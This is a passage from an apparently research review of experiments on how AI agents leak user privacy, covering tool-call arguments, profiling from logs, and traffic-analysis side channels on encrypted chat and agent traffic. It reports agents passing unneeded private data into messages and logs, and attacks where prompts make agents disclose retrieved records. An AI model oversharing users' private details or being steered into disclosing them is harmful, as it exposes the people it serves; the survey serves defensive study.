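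More careful labelling did not help by itself. Mohammadi and colleagues also built a policy modelled on FIDES, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether a destination may receive it. Recovery under this policy was 0.131, no better than with no protection, because a medical search sent to a service approved for medical data passes the check.

Other work supports screening a call's arguments before sending it. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) checked each value in a proposed call and either sent it, withheld it or asked the user. On everyday tasks, this cut the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 0.84 to 0.09. The test covered unnecessary personal details in ordinary calls, so it is stronger evidence for checking before sending than for any claim about ghost calls.

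### What protection cost

A language model graded the agent's final answers on 30 tasks about health, employment and finance. Task success ranged from 0.77 with the allow-list to 0.83 with no guessing. Sending everything scored 0.78, while rewriting and replacing each scored 0.79. The confidence intervals all overlap.

Hiding the topic did not appear to make the answers worse, even when a local substitute replaced an outside search. This may be because the search results contributed little to the answers in the first place, which is quite possible with simulated tools and a planner that already has a good deal of information about leases and illnesses. A question about today's apartment listings would be a harder test, and a generic query would probably do worse on it.

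Guessing saved only a modest amount of time. When the agent searched with DuckDuckGo, guessing cut its median time from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds, or 5.4%. With at least three tools running in parallel, the saving was 12.3%, or 11.3% with rewriting. Most of the waiting came from the language model, which the agent has to consult whether or not it guesses. For a sensitive question, a user might reasonably prefer an agent that waits instead of guessing.

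### How far the results carry

Recovery rates depended on the list of possible answers. When Opus 4.7 had to name the topic without a list, its pooled rate fell from 0.33 to 0.13, even when the researchers accepted any answer close in meaning. For policies that let the calls through, recovery was at least 0.90 when the list contained the true label and ten unrelated ones, but about 0.10 with 150 labels. The observer probably identified the general subject much of the time but chose the wrong label among similar ones. A low score on a long list can therefore hide a serious disclosure, such as when the observer learns that someone is ill but picks the wrong illness.

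The effective sample sizes are also smaller than the numbers of runs. The 90 runs of an unprotected agent on the 30-task set are three repeats of each task, and repeating a task adds little information about tasks outside the set. The 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.59 is about as wide as 90 independent runs would give, so it understates the uncertainty, though not by enough to cast doubt on a gap as large as 0.49 against 0.04.

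The gap also held outside the simulation. When the agent sent its searches to DuckDuckGo, recovery was again 0.49 without protection and 0.04 with rewriting. A test with the search engine Brave gave 0.67 and 0.44, but it had only nine tasks, so the difference is two tasks. On 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for agents, recovery on the privacy-related tasks fell from 0.75 to zero with rewriting. As observers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini recovered fewer topics than Opus 4.7 but ranked the policies similarly. The finding that arguments reveal the topic unless someone changes them before sending therefore has much stronger support than the network result or the failed cache test.

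The weakest part of the prototype is the component that decides what is sensitive. Mohammadi and colleagues compared its labels with those of Opus 4.7 on 394 calls, and the two agreed on only 31% of arguments. The component gave every argument the same label, "intent-revealing", without inspecting any of them. Rewriting probably worked so well partly because the checkpoint treated every query as sensitive. A more selective checkpoint would mislabel some sensitive items as harmless. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers relabelled about a fifth of the sensitive items as harmless. Recovery rose from 0.029 to 0.058 under rewriting and from zero to 0.078 under replacement, compared with 0.116 with no protection.

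## Experiments on logs and tool-call records

A company that runs a search tool or stores an agent's logs can keep its records for months, so it may learn more than the topic of a single run. From enough calls about flights, recipes and prices, it might work out where a user lives, how much they earn and what they believe, even though it never sees the conversation.

### Building a profile from tool calls

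Duan and colleagues built the PrivacyTrace benchmark to measure how well this kind of profiling works. Real people's tool calls are hard to collect along with their private details, so the researchers invented 1,000 people. Each has 17 attributes, including age, citizenship, home city, income, religion, occupation, and physical and mental health. The mix of attributes roughly follows population statistics for 26 countries, so about half of the people live in China or India.

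A language model read each person's full profile and wrote four tasks the person might plausibly have, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The model also played the user while an agent did each task with real tools from 25 servers. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per run. A language model acting as the observer then received a run's tool-call record, without the conversation, and had to fill in all 17 attributes.

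The observer got 17.97% of the attributes right by making plausible guesses without any record, and 26.25% right with the record of one run. That is an increase from about 3.1 to 4.5 attributes per person.

These averages include four identifiers (name, email address, phone number and government ID number) that the observer almost never recovered. Of 16,000 attempts, 35 were correct (34 names and one phone number). If we assume blind guessing never gets an identifier right, accuracy on the other 13 attributes rose from about 23.5% to 34.3%.

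The observer did best on citizenship (57.73%), religion (50.03%) and ethnicity (49.85%). Always answering "China" would be right about citizenship roughly a quarter of the time, so the tool calls helped. But these three attributes are closely related, and much of the success may come from a single clue, such as a city in a weather search.

Shopping runs revealed the most, at 31.86%, followed by travel (28.33%), health (23.25%) and career learning (21.57%). Duan and colleagues suggest that shopping and travel calls contain more specific places, products and budgets. A company that protected only its health tools would therefore leave the more revealing shopping and travel records unprotected.

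Profiling all 4,000 runs with the default observer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost only about $46, or just over one cent per run. Three other models scored between 25.29% and 28.32%, and the most expensive of them, at over $1,000, was not the most accurate.

### Why the scores could be too high or too low

Invented users may be easier to profile than real ones. The model that wrote the tasks was given the whole profile and chose tasks to suit it, whereas a real person's shopping may have little to do with their religion or education. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the tasks, played the users, ran the agent and, in the main test, guessed the profiles, so its guesses may have relied on the same stereotypes as its tasks. Other models scored about as well, so the result probably isn't specific to one model, but language models could easily share those stereotypes.

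In other ways, the invented users probably revealed less than real users would. The instructions for writing the tasks ruled out names, contact details and unrelated sensitive facts, so the low score on identifiers is weak evidence about a real user who asks an agent to book a flight in their own name. Four runs per person is also very little data compared with months of use. An observer that holds the user's account details may not need to infer a name.

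Forcing the observer to guess every attribute earns it some lucky points for common answers, although comparing its score with blind guessing removes most of that advantage. However, strict scoring hides partial successes, since an observer that names the right country but the wrong city gets no credit for location, even if the country is what it wanted to know.

Forced guessing also mixes answers based on evidence with pure guesses. In a separate test, Duan and colleagues let the observer answer only where the record supported an answer. It answered for 17.06% of the attributes, or about three per run, and was right 45.90% of the time, much better than its overall average. More than half of these answers were still wrong, so a company that acted on such profiles would hold many false beliefs about its users.

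### Which fields give the user away

Duan and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the record hidden:

| What the observer could read | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| No record | 17.97% |
| Tool details and call order | 14.53% |
| Tool details, call order and arguments | 27.71% |
| Tool details, call order and returned results | 24.54% |
| The full record | 26.25% |

Compared with tool details and call order alone, arguments added 13.18 percentage points and returned results added 10.01. The arguments contain what the agent asked for on the user's behalf. The results may confirm these requests, but they also include hotels and products unrelated to the user, which may be why the full record did slightly worse than the record without results. Deleting results while keeping arguments would therefore do little to protect users.

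When the log kept no content, the observer scored 14.53%, which is below the score for blind guessing. This doesn't show that such a log reveals nothing, because extra information can't make the best possible observer worse; that observer could always ignore it. The low score shows that this observer used the information badly, perhaps because it gave up safe, common answers for ones it inferred from the tool names. An observer trained on labelled examples might do better, but Duan and colleagues did not test one.

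Their record also had no durations or token counts, which a log can keep even when it omits all text. So leaving out arguments and results probably removes most of what an untrained reader can use, but the experiment doesn't show that it would stop a trained one. Shortening the arguments protects much less, since the log observer that Mohammadi and colleagues tested still named the topic in 24% of runs.

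### One server or every call

A tool server sees only its own calls, whereas a gateway, a central service that all of an agent's calls pass through, sees everything. To compare the two fairly, Duan and colleagues had to allow for the fact that a run using five servers produces five server records but only one gateway record. They therefore gave each run the same weight in all three conditions:

| Observer | Attributes guessed correctly |
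|---|---|
| No record | 17.95% |
| One server | 24.24% |
| Gateway, one run | 27.33% |

Access to a single server's calls improved on blind guessing by 6.29 points, about two-thirds of the 9.38-point improvement at the gateway, which sees every call. Spreading an agent's calls across several companies would therefore protect the user less than one might hope, and would give more companies a partial profile.

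The most revealing servers included those for flight search, web search, weather, time and geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates. Even a weather request can be sensitive, because it usually includes a location.

A gateway can also link different runs by the same user. With all four of a person's runs, the observer got 32.77% of the attributes right, compared with an average of 26.25% for single runs. However, the observer got 31.86% right from shopping runs alone, so linking all four areas added less than a percentage point to the result from the most revealing one. Much of the gain over the single-run average may come from having the shopping run in the record. We can't tell from this experiment how much an observer would gain from hundreds of linked runs. The observer scored higher on records with 21 to 40 calls than on those with one to five (29.26% against 20.87%), but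 the longer runs also involved different tasks and servers.

All of these observers were passive. A website that shapes the choices an agent sees can learn much more from its own request log. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.89 for recovering the concepts in a query and 0.80 for recovering user profiles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, for three of the four agents, between 7% and 26% of the simulated users' conversations revealed nothing usable.

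### Reconstructing the request

*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a tool server can reconstruct a user's request from the calls it receives. A language model takes one call at a time, guesses its purpose from the tool's description, refines the guess using the arguments and checks it against the result. It then combines its guesses into one statement of what the user wanted.

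Across the six models that Yao and colleagues tried, between 73% and 86% of the reconstructions matched the original request, according to three other language models that acted as judges. These figures are not comparable with the 26.25% from PrivacyTrace. Reconstructing a request is usually easier than inferring someone's religion, because the agent made the calls to answer that request. If an agent asks a weather tool about Paris, the user probably wanted to know the weather there. The server in this experiment also received every call for the request, as a gateway would.

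Removing any one of the tool descriptions, arguments or results, together with the step that analysed it, lowered the share of matches by 14 to 22 points. Removing the arguments most impaired the recovery of names of people, places and products. When a user asked which languages people speak in Brazil, the model without arguments inferred that the question was about "a specific country" and whether Portuguese was one of its languages, which still narrows the list of countries considerably.

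In one of Yao and colleagues' examples from sensitive areas, a user with high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes asks for a diet plan. The agent puts all three conditions into the tool-call arguments, and the reconstruction repeats them. This is closer to a breach than to a side channel. One of the calls also contains an age, a weight and a height that don't appear in the request, so a server that treats its records as accurate might store details the user never gave.

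The user's reasons were harder to recover. In another example, a user checks a bank's finances before investing in it. The reconstruction includes the bank's name and the kind of analysis, but not whether the user wants to invest or lend.

The evidence on sensitive requests is thin. The test used computer-generated conversations from the ToolACE dataset. Only 204 of the 11,300 conversations contain the word "health", and some of those are about the health of the environment.

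### How private data gets into the records

The tasks in PrivacyTrace contained no sensitive facts unrelated to the request. Deployed agents often have access to such facts, for example when a scheduling agent can open a patient's whole file. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on more information than a task requires.

The benchmark's 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and company administration. In a typical scenario, the agents have access to 29 private fields but need only three. A leak occurs if any of the other fields appears in an answer, a message or a log, even if no outsider sees it. The benchmark therefore measures breaches of data minimisation, the principle that a system should share only what the task requires. It does not measure what an observer could infer.

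| Where the data appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Memory shared between agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Tool arguments (smaller test) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

The first three figures come from 4,979 runs with five models, all from 2024. In 41.7% of the runs, the messages or shared memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an audit of final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

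The smaller test used 100 scenarios per model and also covered logs, which generally leaked private data more often than tool arguments did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leak rates were 85% for logs and 74% for arguments. The logs included the model's written reasoning, in which it might mention a diagnosis before deciding not to send it to a tool. Anyone with access to such a log, such as a monitoring supplier or an outsider who finds it exposed, may therefore see private data that no tool provider received.

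The exact leak rates are less certain than the finding that messages between agents leaked more often than final answers. In another test, which used four popular frameworks for building agents and no attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but messages leaked in 69.3% of that test's attack-free runs, so attacks can't be the reason. Messages leaked more often than final answers for all five models. The rates were 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 96.2% and 47.5% with Mistral Large.

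*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a more active opponent, a user who writes prompts to make the agent reveal private material. The user can't read the internal logs but can see the agent's answers and, in some tests, its tool arguments or the results that tools return.

When the agent drew on stored records of past interactions, the attacks extracted every record it had looked up, with all five models. When it drew on a small collection of documents, 80% to 98% of attempts revealed at least some of what it had retrieved, but at most 21% revealed all of it. For tool arguments, 27% to 100% of attempts revealed something, depending on the model.

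When Huang and colleagues removed the requests for private material from their prompts, leaks through tool arguments fell to between 0% and 3%. El Yagoubi and colleagues found rates of 62% to 86%, but the tests were very different. Huang and colleagues' agent had five documents and a simple task, and a leak counted only if a particular item came out. El Yagoubi and colleagues' agents worked with dozens of personal details, any unneeded detail that came out counted as a leak, and the sample may also have included attacks. The higher figures are probably the better warning for a business whose agents work from full customer files, but neither study gives a general rate for tool calls.

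Leaks are also easy to undercount. Huang and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found private information in 100 of them, including 12 that a search for exact matches had missed. Reworded leaks were far more common in AgentLeak, where they made up 82% of detected leaks. An agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code. A filter that looks for codes and account numbers would leave that diagnosis in the log.

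## Experiments on encrypted chat traffic

When a user chats with a language model, the server sends back hundreds of small encrypted messages whose sizes and timing depend on the words in the answer. A network carrier can observe both, although it can't read an agent's tool calls or logs. Most experiments on this leak involve a person chatting directly with a model, without an agent.

### How a streamed answer leaks

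Encryption adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message. When a server streams its answer token by token, an observer who knows that number can subtract it from each message's size to get the length of the text inside.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "I need more details about your rash." Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters. The sizes below assume 100 bytes of overhead per message.

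| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Size if each message holds one token | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Size if each message repeats the text so far | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |

When Weiss and colleagues tested ChatGPT, each message it sent repeated the response so far. An observer can still find the length of the text added each time by subtracting each message's size from the next one's.

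The lengths alone don't determine the sentence, since "I gave your brother three blue hats." produces the same sequence. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. To choose among them, the observer needs to know what an assistant is likely to write.

The gaps between messages depend on how long the model takes to generate each token. A basic model takes about as long to generate an easy word as a hard one, so its gaps reveal little. Many services now use methods that speed up predictable passages more than difficult ones, so the gaps vary with the content.

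### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues trained two language models to turn sequences of lengths into text, one for the first sentence of an answer and one for the rest. They used about 550,000 GPT-4 answers for training and 10,000 others for testing. A separate program scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match.

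| Result | First sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in meaning (score above 0.5) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Nearly the same (score above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Identical, character for character | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's summary presents the figures for first sentences as shares of all responses, and later work such as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) does the same with similar figures. The distinction between first sentences and full responses matters less for identifying the topic than for recovering the details, because an assistant's first sentence often restates the question.

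The success threshold of 0.5 is also low. One answer was about the harm that alcohol does to the liver, and the reconstruction was about the harm it does to sleep. The reconstruction scored 0.66 and counted as a success. The observer would have learned that the user asked about alcohol and health but would have been wrong about which health problem.

The attack worked largely because ChatGPT's answers follow predictable patterns. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on general web text instead of an assistant's answers, success on first sentences fell to 5%. But anyone with a subscription can collect an assistant's answers, and a model trained on them may also work on another assistant with a similar style. The models trained on GPT-4's answers succeeded on 30% to 41% of first sentences from Microsoft's Copilot.

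This attack is now mostly of historical interest because it relied on services that sent tokens one at a time without disguising their lengths. Even in 2024, its success rate fell to 17.7% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Providers have since added padding or grouped tokens less predictably, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the method as now ineffective.

### What faster decoding adds

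Speculative decoding is a popular way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects and discards the rest. If the large model accepts them all, the server gets several tokens in little more time than it would need for one. Predictable text arrives faster because the large model accepts more of the drafted tokens.

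In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found signs of such methods in OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests. The April 2024 version answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones, such as writing a program to recognise prime numbers.

On the ChatGPT website, their classifier used the timing and sizes of messages to tell medical questions from programming questions. It was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% by guessing. When the user asked for a story in one of ten languages, the classifier identified the language just under half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. These are broad distinctions, and an observer would need much more information to learn which illness someone has.

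Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one message, which made timing attacks less accurate. Using timing alone, Carlini and Nasr identified which of two known prompts a user had sent only 60% of the time. They identified it every time once they used the size of each message to work out how many tokens it held and corrected for the grouping.

An observer's training data can also go out of date, so the observer may have to keep collecting examples. Timing patterns recorded for Claude still worked a month later. Those for GPT-3.5 suddenly stopped working after about a month, and those for GPT-4 gradually became less useful, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the models.

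In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) showed that speculative decoding affects message sizes as well as timing. When the drafted tokens are correct, the server may send several together in a larger message. Padding every token to the same length does not hide how many there are, and the attack still worked more than half the time when the researchers did this.

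The observer had to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Across four decoding methods, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% when the model's word choice was fairly predictable, and from 24% to 99.6% when it was more random.

However, the observer had trained on the exact questions used to test it. When the researchers reworded them, its best accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%, depending on the method. In another test, the observer trained on questions about a separate list of common diseases. It named a disease with symptoms similar to the right one in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% by guessing.

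Sizes were a much better clue than timing. With a server more than 1,500 miles away, the attack was 77.6% accurate using sizes and 14.4% accurate using timing alone. Wei and colleagues also conclude that a busy server would not affect the size-based attack, but the evidence is weaker. They simulated the load instead of creating it, and their method used arrival times to decide which messages belonged together, so irregular delays could disrupt the size-based attack too.

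### Whisper Leak: finding one topic among many

An observer running a surveillance programme may only want to find the few conversations that concern a particular topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is possible on 28 models. Their observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. It records the sizes and timing of encrypted replies but cannot alter or decrypt them.

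The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and sent each version to every model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They added extra spaces at random to keep caching from affecting the results. In each trial they held back 20 of the 100 versions, so that they tested the classifier on wordings that were not in its training data.

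The main score summarises how well a classifier identifies conversations about money laundering without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 46% because nearly half of the test conversations were on that topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Sizes were again usually more useful than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave at most 64%. It is less clear why some models leaked less than others. The attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which sent about four tokens per message, but only 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which appeared to send tokens one at a time.

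The topic may have been unusually easy to spot. Many of the 100 versions are short questions that are likely to get almost the same reply, that money laundering is illegal, and few questions on Quora would get a similar one. McDonald and Bar Or report no test against similar questions, such as whether tax evasion is a crime, so the classifier might have learned to recognise a brief legal answer instead of the subject of money laundering. They also tested only one topic, so the scores may not apply to topics that people ask about in more varied ways, such as an illness or a political protest.

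### False alarms when the topic is rare

In real traffic, hardly any conversations would be about money laundering. Suppose that one in 10,000 is, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, 100 are on the topic, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one unrelated conversation in 11,000.

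An observer can reduce false alarms by flagging only the conversations it is surest about, at the cost of missing more of the others. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the precision, which is the share of alarms that would be right, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic:

| Model | Precision when catching 5% of targets | When catching 20% | When catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
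| Eight models, including Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, run by Microsoft | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For 17 models, the observer could apparently identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This would resolve the objection about rare topics, but the experiment was too small to establish the result.

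McDonald and Bar Or measured false alarms in much smaller tests and projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. The figures imply that each test had about 2,340 unrelated conversations, because a single false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% precision in the table. A precision of 100% means that there were no false alarms, so just one is enough to cut the estimate to 10.5%.

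The test produced no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 780, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 4% of alarms would be correct for an observer that catches half of the targets, and 1.5% for one that catches a fifth. The true precision might also be close to 100%. To show that at least half of the alarms would be correct for an observer that catches a fifth of the targets, a test would need to establish a false alarm rate no higher than about one in 50,000, but the whole experiment had only 11,716 unrelated questions.

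McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading these projections conservatively. In announcing the research, Microsoft also called them projections limited by the test data, though it described the threat as practical. A false alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 23 false alarms per test, so the results rule out that rate for the best-scoring models at these settings. The attack therefore does better than the worked example assumes, but we don't know by how much.

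An alarm can also be useful without being reliable. Even in the worked example, a flagged conversation is about 90 times as likely as an average one to be on the topic. An agency with an easy way to check its suspicions could use the alarms as a shortlist, but this would harm the thousands of people wrongly included.

Watching the same person repeatedly would also help the observer. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has two conversations on the topic, and that the observer acts only if the classifier flags both. With the same detection and false alarm rates, about 45% of the users flagged twice would have discussed the topic. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they may not be. For example, a law student who often asks whether things are illegal could cause repeated false alarms.

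All of these measurements predate the fixes that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced between August and October 2025.

### NetEcho: recovering whole conversations

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made a more ambitious attempt to recover both the user's question and the answer. The observer has the advantage of knowing which application the user is talking to and, as an ordinary customer, having already sent it between 5,000 and 10,000 similar questions. Collecting these examples from commercial services cost about $40. The hidden conversations were all either requests for a medical diagnosis or questions about contract clauses, with ten possible topics in each field.

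NetEcho first infers the topic from the traffic and finds stored conversations that produced similar traffic. One language model then writes an answer that resembles the stored examples and fits the observed lengths, and another guesses the question. The system sends the guessed question to the application and checks whether the resulting traffic looks more like the original. It repeats this up to three times.

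Using both token counts and lengths, the classifier identified the correct topic in 73% to 98% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. For full conversations, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, counting a result as a success if its average similarity to the original question and answer was at least 50%.

That threshold was very easy to reach for the medical conversations. The questions had a standard structure, so the stored examples that NetEcho retrieved at the start were already close in meaning to the hidden question, with an average similarity of 0.94. Its final guesses scored between 0.94 and 0.96, so the score barely distinguishes recovering a patient's symptoms from finding another patient's completed form.

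The legal conversations are better evidence. NetEcho raised the similarity of the questions from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The character-by-character similarity of the answers rose from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94. The smallest gain was on GPT-4o's API, where the observer could see only the combined length of several tokens. The largest was on a system the researchers ran themselves, where the observer used the same language model as the target.

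NetEcho was not tested on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which pad and group their messages. An application built on one of these companies' models may still leak, because it can receive tokens in groups and pass them to its users one at a time. For medical questions, the classifier identified the topic 92% of the time from the traffic of a chatbot built on GPT, compared with 73% from the traffic of GPT-4o's API.

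The attack also worked in a larger test with 100 legal topics, for which the researchers spent $1,000 collecting examples. But all the hidden conversations came from fields the observer had prepared for, so the experiments don't show whether the attack would work on unrelated traffic. Recovering 1,200 conversations took about 150 hours on graphics processors, or seven and a half minutes each. At that rate, spying on a few people is practical, but reading everyone's conversations would take a lot of computing time.

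### What carries over to agents

An agent's connection to its model can leak information in much the same way if the provider streams the replies, as OpenAI does for Codex. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted chat requests into six kinds, such as coding and summarising, with 76.7% accuracy (chance is 16.7%). They also found that traffic between agents and their models can reveal the type of task.

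Attacks that depend on streaming may not work on an agent's tool calls, however, because nobody needs to read those calls as the model writes them. If the server sends each call as one complete message, an eavesdropper can't see the sequence of token lengths.

The text also differs, because a model working for an agent often produces a tool name and a few search terms in a fixed format, or a block of code. A system trained on chat answers would probably reconstruct these badly, given how poorly the one trained on web text did on ChatGPT. With suitable training examples, the fixed format might help an observer by showing where the search terms begin, but none of the chat experiments tried this.

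Agents also reveal the size of what they send to the model, which these experiments mostly ignored. If the agent re-sends its full history every round, the carrier can compare the sizes of successive uploads to estimate how much text the tool returned, even if the provider disguises the length of every reply.

New tasks are likely to be harder for an observer to recognise with agents than with chat. *SkillWatermark* argues that these classifiers depend on having seen the user's prompt during training. Whisper Leak's classifier did recognise new wordings on a narrow topic, but the fall in accuracy that Wei and colleagues found shows that specific questions are harder. An outsider may also be unable to reproduce the rest of an agent's long prompt well enough to collect realistic examples.

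Finally, the observer has to be able to see the traffic between the agent and the model. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see it. If the agent runs in a data centre, that person sees only the user's connection to the agent, while the calls to the model travel between companies, mixed with those of other customers. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that network analysis needs a classifier for each agent and provider, and that even a correct classification doesn't identify the user or program responsible.

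## Experiments on encrypted agent traffic

A network observer can usually measure several encrypted connections during an agent run, but only one during a chat conversation. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of Claude Code, a programming agent, while it answered a question, and aligned the recording with the agent's log. A burst of traffic appeared near the start of each step, and the traffic differed between steps. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to the company running the model, because that company carries out Claude Code's searches. When the agent opened a page, the recording showed an address lookup followed by a download from the site.

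An observer can therefore use the destinations an agent contacts, the bursts of traffic at each step and the order of the steps. None of these depends on token lengths, which chat providers have learned to disguise. How much they reveal depends partly on where the observer monitors the traffic, and five research groups have each monitored a different part of it.

| Study | Traffic the observer sees | What it tries to name |
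|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | A research agent's visits to websites | The user's request and personal traits |
| Zhang and colleagues | A user's browser talking to an agent service | Which of 50 agents the user chose |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | A team of agents calling a model | Which of ten kinds of task |
| Li and colleagues | Everything entering or leaving the agent's machine | Whether the run is malicious; which of five kinds of work |
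| Dangol | Messages between agents | Which of nine kinds of workflow |

### Destinations that give away the request

A research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading many pages and writing a report. Some people run one on their own computer to keep their questions away from AI companies. An internet provider or an office firewall can then monitor the page visits from that computer. GPT Researcher, the open-source agent in the main tests by Jeong and colleagues, averaged 65 to 78 domains per request. They report a range of 70 to 140, but the top of that range comes from another agent, AutoGen, whose recordings also included advertisers and trackers.

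The observer sees the names of the sites but not the individual pages or search terms. It gives a language model five example site lists, each paired with the request that produced it, and asks the model to write the request behind a new list. The requests came from three public collections of search tasks, and the researchers set aside 20 from each for testing.

Two requests can use different words and still send an agent to the same sites, so Jeong and colleagues designed a score that ignores wording. GPT-4 compared each guess with the original on four points, giving between 0 and 1 for each:

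| What should match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Purpose, such as comparing or booking | 0.77 |
| Type of source or service, such as visa rules or symptoms | 0.735 |
| Specific subject | 0.52 |
| Level of detail, such as "Italy" or "Rome" | 0.64 |

The paper's headline claim is that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's "functional and domain knowledge". That figure comes from the first two rows, which show average similarity scores over 20 requests, not the share of requests recovered. Jeong and colleagues would count it as a success if the observer guessed a question about work visas in southern Europe when the user had asked for a comparison of digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. The lower score for the specific subject suggests that an observer often learns what kind of information the user wants but not the exact subject. A separate rating of overall similarity, also by a language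 model, averaged only 0.415.

Partial credit on this scale is also fairly easy to get. Guesses based on only 2% of the sites (one or two names) still scored 0.345 for purpose and 0.41 for type of source. The headline scores came from the most favourable combination of agent and requests. They fell to 0.585 and 0.615 on another collection of requests, and were between 0.54 and 0.63 with two other agents.

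Nearly all of the observer's success came from the site names. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve the results, although the paper's summary describes an attack on IP addresses and timings. An observer who saw only IP addresses would learn less, because many sites can share one address. Labelled examples helped, but the observer scored 0.665 and 0.63 on the first two points without any. With only 20% of the sites, it scored 0.725 and 0.695.

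If the agent in the lease example then opened pages at a tenants' union and a legal aid charity, the carrier could guess the subject from those names alone. This works only if the agent fetches the pages over the user's connection and the site names are visible. Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has no VPN and that address lookups and the site names sent when opening a connection are unencrypted. OpenAI's Deep Research browses from the provider's servers, so the user's carrier would see none of its visits. The site lists for GPT Researcher came from the agent's own software instead of captured packets, so they were probably cleaner than anything a carrier would see.

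### Profiling a user from a week of visits

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the list of sites an agent visits reveals its user's personal traits. They used invented people with 32 traits each. A language model wrote three to five requests for each of seven sessions, working five of the person's traits into the requests. Another language model then tried to infer all 32 traits from the sites the agent had visited.

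The figure of "up to 19 of 32 traits" is the best result for any one person. For most people, the observer's guesses came close to the truth (a similarity above 0.7) on 12 to 14 traits. With three sessions instead of seven, they usually came close on 6 to 10.

The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90), employment status (0.88) and language spoken at home (0.86). If the invented people resemble the US population, an observer who saw no traffic could score well on several of these by always answering "insured", "not a veteran" and "English". Duan and colleagues' test of tool-call records showed how much blind guessing can contribute, but these scores don't separate it out.

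Increasing the number of sessions from three to seven raised the average score by between 0.05 and 0.08 in each of the four groups of traits. This is better evidence that the traffic helped, since more sessions would not improve a blind guess. The gain is real but much smaller than a reader would expect from "19 of 32".

### Recognising an agent by its rhythm

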